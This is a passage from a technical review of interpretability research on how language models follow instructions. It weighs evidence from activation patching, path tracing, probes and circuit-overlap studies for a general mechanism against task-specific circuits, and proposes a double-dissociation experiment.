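This second problem is more serious in some networks than in others. Asiaee also built a four-layer transformer in which training changed only three of the 16 heads, then added three decoy heads whose activations changed a lot but barely affected the output. Activation patching still found most of the right heads, with an overlap of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the heads whose activations had changed most gave an overlap of 0.48. Activation patching can therefore find the components that training changed, at least in a small network with few changes.

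Asiaee then asked whether these components are also the best place to train. A proof in the paper bounds how much worse a locally trained model can be than a fully trained one:

loss(local) − loss(full) ≤ L(δ + ε)

Here δ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fully trained model, and ε is the error with which local training can reproduce the patched model. L bounds how fast the loss changes with the outputs. Finding good components makes δ small, but ε can still be large, because local training has to produce the right activations by changing only a limited set of weights.

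To test this, Asiaee trained adapters, which are small weight updates to an otherwise frozen model, in selected layers of Pythia-410M. Every version had the same number of trainable weights. On GSM8K, the average test loss was 1.310 for layers chosen by patching, 1.278 for randomly chosen layers and 1.227 for an adapter spread over the whole model. On the other two subjects, the layers chosen by patching did slightly better than random ones, but by less than the variation between training runs. Asiaee chose the layers by their attention-head scores, although MLP blocks had the largest effects, so choosing layers by their MLP scores might still work better.

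## Is there one instruction-following module or many task-specific circuits?

A language model can follow instructions to name a country's currency, leave out commas or write a cheerful review. It might use one general mechanism for every instruction, or a separate circuit (a set of connected components) for each task. Or it might go through the same sequence of steps each time, but with partly different components.

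Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue against a general mechanism. They contrast their view with the idea of an "instruction-following dimension", a direction in a model's states that predicts whether it will comply, which they trace to *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024). Sun and colleagues favour shared steps with partly different components. The three conditions for modular structure distinguish these positions:

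| Position | Distinct function | Limited effect on other parts | Reuse across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanism | One part handles any instruction | Disabling it spares abilities that need no instruction | Same components for every task |
| Separate circuits | Each circuit handles one task | Disabling one spares the other tasks | None |
| Shared steps | Each group of components does one step | Depends on how far the groups overlap between tasks | Same steps, partly different components |

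### Tracing paths through the model

Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that tasks share some steps and that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors". In their account, early layers build the vector with mostly the same heads for every task, and the vector then determines which later heads process the query. They believe that layers act jointly, so they distrust methods that test one component at a time and instead traced paths through the 1B models without changing any states.

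The method treats the model as linear for one prompt at a time. In the simplest kind of MLP, a neuron passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Once the model has processed a prompt, a researcher can record which neurons are on and write the MLP as

MLP(h) = W₂ D W₁ h

Here W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For this prompt, the MLP amounts to a single matrix. Bigoulaeva and colleagues treat the rescaling steps the same way, and the attention weights are already known numbers. The result is valid only for inputs very close to the original one.

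The output is then a sum over paths. Each path is a chain of matrices from one input token to the final position. In each layer, a path can go through one of the H attention heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 2(H + 1) options. A model with 16 layers of 16 heads would have 34¹⁶ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁴, before counting the tokens each head could read.

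To make the tracing manageable, Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow each head only to the token it attends to most. If a head gives 40% of its attention to "animal" and 35% to "fly", they ignore "fly". They also keep a path only if its own contribution to the output ranks the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. They then count the remaining paths for each starting token and how often each head appears in them.

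### Where the paths start

In most tasks, the last token of the instruction produced the most high-ranking paths. Bigoulaeva and colleagues consider this informative because earlier tokens have more possible routes to the output, so by chance alone they would produce the most high-ranking paths.

The exception was the flying task, whose instruction has two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most paths in this task came from the first full stop. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say this is because the first sentence is already a complete instruction, and they see the result as further evidence that the model summarises instructions before it reads the query. The active heads at the first full stop also resembled those at the end of the colour instruction, while those at the final full stop were very different. Perhaps the first full stop carries the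 task and the second carries the answer format. If so, their patching experiment copied the less informative token for this task, because it always used the last one.

However, the first full stop has more possible routes because it comes earlier. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also write in an appendix that they did not conduct path analysis on the animal tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless they mean only the more extensive tracing.

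The comparison between tokens is also narrow, covering only positions 7 to 16 according to the appendix. In the antonym instruction, position 7 is the end of the word "antonym" and position 8 is the full stop, so the comparison includes only one instruction token before the full stop. When they followed the two or three most attended tokens instead of one, the end of "antonym" produced more high-ranking paths than the full stop in every model they ran. This is consistent with a model that uses individual words of the instruction as well as a summary.

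### Do different instructions use different heads?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that different instructions have similar sets of active heads in early layers and different sets in later layers. They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of heads active in both conditions divided by the number active in at least one. However, the Jaccard table in the main text compares following one token per head with following two within the same task, not different instructions.

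The comparison between instructions is in the appendix and covers only comparatives and antonyms. These are the values at the last instruction token:

| Tokens followed per head | Checkpoint | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | SFT | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 1 | DPO | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Base | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 2 | SFT | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
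| 2 | DPO | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | DPO | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The early heads are similar, but this may be because the instructions are similar. Both begin with "Given an adjective, state its" and end with a full stop, so early heads at the full stop attend to nearly the same text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that the overlap is usually lower at the neighbouring tokens, which suggests a special computation at the full stop. The token before the full stop differs between the instructions, which could explain the lower overlap there but not the lower overlap after the full stop.

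The later heads differ less than the claim suggests. For two lists of equal length, an index of 0.50 means they share two-thirds of their heads, and 0.73 means they share 84%. The lowest value, 0.29, could come from two shared heads out of only seven. In layers 6 to 9, the overlap mostly rises when the trace follows more tokens, and in the base model it reaches 1.00, so the two tasks have the same active heads.

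The tracing method also matters about as much as the task. Within a single task, traces following one token per head and traces following two had similarity indices of only 0.24 to 0.48 in layers 14 and 15, partly because following more tokens adds heads. The larger traces may also be less reliable. Bigoulaeva and colleagues list 20 samples for two tokens and 15 for three in their table of running times, although the captions of the similarity tables give 100.

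They also say that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for circuit selection. In layers 6 to 9, the tuned models have less overlap between the two tasks than the base model in every setting, as expected if this is true. This pattern doesn't hold in layers 10 to 15, where the tuned models have more overlap when two tokens per head are used.

### Does the vector select a circuit?

Even a clear difference in later heads would not show that the instruction vector caused it, because the trace involves no intervention. The trace also keeps only paths that favour the correct answer, which for the query "happy" is "happier" in one task and "sad" in the other. The paths could therefore involve different heads because the answers differ, even if the instruction vector plays no part in selecting those heads.

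A further difficulty is that the linear maps hold fixed, for each prompt, where heads attend and which neurons are on. An instruction could act as a selector by changing either of these, which would redirect later processing. The maps can therefore describe the route the model took but not why it took that route.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues connect the consistently active heads to their patching results, because the layers with those heads often appear in the best combinations of layers. For example, most of the best three-layer patches for antonyms in the tuned 1B models include layer 14 or 15. But in the SFT model, copying layers 3, 14 and 15 together worked no better than copying layer 3 alone.

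A direct test would combine the two methods by copying either the comparative state or the antonym state into the filler token before the same bare query, then tracing the paths in each case. Because the text would be identical, any difference in the later heads would have to come from the copied state. In both cases, the trace should keep paths that affect the difference between "happier" and "sad", because keeping paths towards the correct answer could favour different paths in each case.

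### The same steps with different components

Sun and colleagues intervened on the model to test whether different tasks share components. They used weight patching to rank components separately for each of six IFEval instructions. Heads and neurons had similar roles across all six, but the top-ranked components had limited overlap.

Sun and colleagues then took the 2,000 highest-ranked neurons before the anchor layer for one instruction, copied those neurons' tuned weights into the base model, and tested it on all six instructions. The neurons usually helped most with the instruction they were selected for, but often helped with others too. They conclude that the instructions share a "common mechanistic template" with partly task-specific components.

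This is better evidence than comparing rankings, because it measures what the components do. Limited overlap can also be far above chance. For example, the 3B model has roughly 139,000 neurons before its anchor layer, so two random sets of 2,000 would share only about 29.

However, the design makes a general mechanism harder to find. The scores depend on the difference between the model's states with and without a constraint, such as avoiding commas in an essay. Both prompts still ask for an essay, so anything the model does to handle requests in general largely cancels out, leaving what is specific to the constraint.

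The shared steps may not be specific to instruction following either. The arithmetic study described earlier found almost the same sequence of early MLPs, attention layers and later MLPs, so this sequence could be a common way for transformers to use information from earlier in a prompt. To show that it is specific to instruction following, researchers would need to check whether it also appears in tasks without instructions, such as continuing a story.

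Some evidence suggests that instructions act mainly on later stages of computation. *Instructions Shape Production of Language, not Processing* (2026) reports probes on five tasks in which a model judges a piece of text. Changing the prompt had little effect on the task information the probes found at the text's tokens, but a larger effect at the output tokens. A shared output stage could explain this, but so could separate circuits that all act late.

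### The case against a general mechanism

Rocchetti and Ferrara looked for a signal, shared across tasks, that a response satisfies its instruction. They tested instruction-tuned models from three families on nine tasks: character count, word count, JSON format, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality. For each task, they trained specialist probes to distinguish responses that satisfied the instruction from those that did not. They also trained general probes on all nine tasks together.

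| Average probe accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mean of the nine specialists | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Specialist for topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The general probes fall 4 to 8 percentage points below the mean of the specialist probes, but they do better than the topic specialist in all three models. This gap is only modest evidence against a general signal, because a single probe fitted to nine criteria would probably lose some accuracy even if the model had a general signal. The general probes' success doesn't establish a general signal either, since a probe could combine several task-specific signals.

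Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested each specialist probe on the other tasks. Transfer was mostly weak, but the topic probe for Llama reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. They take this as evidence that related tasks share skills. But topic and word exclusion don't seem closely related, so the transfer could also reflect a somewhat broader signal.

In a third experiment, they removed the information that a probe for task B used and then tested the probe for task A. To do this, they repeatedly trained a linear probe for B and removed the direction it relied on, until a new probe was less than 55% accurate. They measured the effect on A as

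normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, a fall from 90% to 70% would be a drop of 0.5. They report only a few dependencies between tasks, mostly in one direction. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information about sentiment and word exclusion. Removing the general probe's information had little effect on most specialists. (The individual drops appear only as colours in a heat map.)

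The experiment, which Rocchetti and Ferrara call a causal ablation, measures the accuracy of a probe rather than the model's behaviour. As the earlier examples showed, a probe can rely on information that the model ignores. The experiment therefore shows that the probes for different tasks use mostly different information, but it doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms to follow the instructions.

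Rocchetti and Ferrara collected responses in advance from four language models and existing texts, then had each tested model read them in a single pass, so the tested models weren't following the instructions here either. Many of the incorrect examples were correct responses to a different request, such as a 20-word sentence paired with a prompt for five words. A model may recognize a correct response differently from how it produces one.

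This also undermines their conclusion that models monitor their compliance while writing rather than plan it in advance. The probes performed at chance before the response began, but no other outcome was likely, because the researchers had chosen the response and a state before it can't contain information about text the model has not yet read.

Some probes may have picked up other features of the data. The tasks of including and excluding a word used the same list of words, and both required checking whether a word appears, with opposite answers. A probe for that check should do about equally well on both tasks, but accuracy in Qwen was 0.68 for inclusion and 0.83 for exclusion.

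Evidence for separate circuits also comes from arithmetic. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models the same expressions with different requests. The models used different circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and to write it out in words. They used similar circuits to calculate from numerals and from number words, so the circuits seem to depend more on the task than on the vocabulary.

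But these circuits may leave out the components that recognize the instruction. Kisako and colleagues found the circuits by comparing pairs of prompts within the same task. Paired word problems, for example, differed only in their numbers. Such a comparison can't detect a component that identifies the task, so a general mechanism could still process both kinds of request and pass them to different circuits.

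### Why low overlap doesn't prove separate modules

As with the heads for instructions and examples, comparing only the top-ranked components can hide shared ones. If two tasks depended on the same 200 neurons, all equally important, and small measurement errors determined the ranking, their top-20 lists would share only two neurons on average. Low overlap is most informative when a few components have much larger effects than the rest.

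Circuits with little overlap can also do each other's work. To test this, Kisako and colleagues keep only the circuit for task B intact, give the model a prompt from task A, and replace all other signals with those from a corrupted prompt. Using m for the score on task A, they calculate

faithfulness = average of [m(B's circuit) − m(corrupted)] / [m(intact) − m(corrupted)]

If the intact model scores 4, the corrupted run scores −4 and B's circuit scores 2, then B's circuit recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the performance on task A.

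In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, measuring how much the circuits overlapped and how well each performed the other tasks. Circuits for different grammatical and lexical tasks overlapped little. They still performed one another's tasks better than they performed tasks such as reasoning, a relationship that measuring overlap alone would have missed.

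High overlap is not conclusive either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with particular types of aphasia, a language disorder. If two random sets contain L₁ and L₂ of a model's N heads, they should share about L₁L₂/N heads. Sets for different types of aphasia shared 517 heads in all, compared with 165 expected by chance. Sets from different tests also shared heads, but when removing a set produced one type of aphasia on one test, it rarely did so on another.

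Removing components can be misleading too if a study measures only a few abilities. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the effects of removing single heads from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing one head in an early layer lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 78.5% to 1.3%, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.2 percentage points. It also lowered scores by 68.3 points on a programming test and 47.8 on a test of common sense. If the study had used only GSM8K and MMLU, the head would have looked like a maths module.

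### A double dissociation for instructions

Of the three conditions, reuse is the hardest for a general mechanism to meet, because the top components differ between tasks. Such a mechanism is still possible because the main experiments on differences between tasks tend to cancel out whatever the tasks share. Some evidence suggests that separate circuits have distinct functions, but the neurons that Sun and colleagues restored often help with other instructions, so the circuits are not fully separate. Shared steps fit these results best but only partly meet the reuse condition, since the steps recur more clearly than the components do. A limited effect on other abilities is the least tested condition for all three positions.

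A double dissociation could address this condition and distinguish the positions. A researcher could use the capital and currency instructions with the same countries, identify components for each on half of the prompts, and disable each set while testing the other half. The score should be instructional accuracy (whether the answer is the right type), so that factual mistakes don't count as failures. The positions predict different results:

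| Components disabled | Capital instruction | Currency instruction | Unrelated instructions | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanism | Fails | Fails | Fail | Normal |
| Capital circuit | Fails | Works | Works | Normal |
| Currency circuit | Works | Fails | Works | Normal |

The last two rows together would be a double dissociation between tasks and strong evidence for separate circuits. Evidence for a general mechanism would require a different double dissociation, between instruction following and another ability, such as factual recall. Disabling the candidate mechanism should disrupt the model's ability to follow all instructions, including those not used to find the mechanism, but leave factual recall intact. Disabling some other set of components should make the model get facts wrong while still giving the right type of answer. Both dissociations could hold in the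 same model if a general mechanism passed requests to separate circuits.

The test should check whether disabling the capital circuit also stops the model from naming capitals in ordinary prose. If it does, the circuit may hold facts about capitals rather than handle the instruction. Disabling random sets of components, matched for size and layer, would show how much damage any removal causes. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar crossed design for two kinds of grammar, testing each set of components on both kinds and comparing it with random components. Hanna and colleagues warn against setting components to zero, because models rarely produce such states, so substituting activations from another prompt would be better.

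If tasks share steps, disabling the components for one task should damage that task most and others somewhat. To test whether the steps are the same, a researcher could disable the early neurons and then restore the state at the anchor layer. This should bring back the behaviour if the early neurons affect it by producing that state. The same restoration should not help after disabling the late neurons. If this pattern held for many instructions with different components, but not for tasks without instructions, it would be good evidence for a sequence of steps specific to instruction following.
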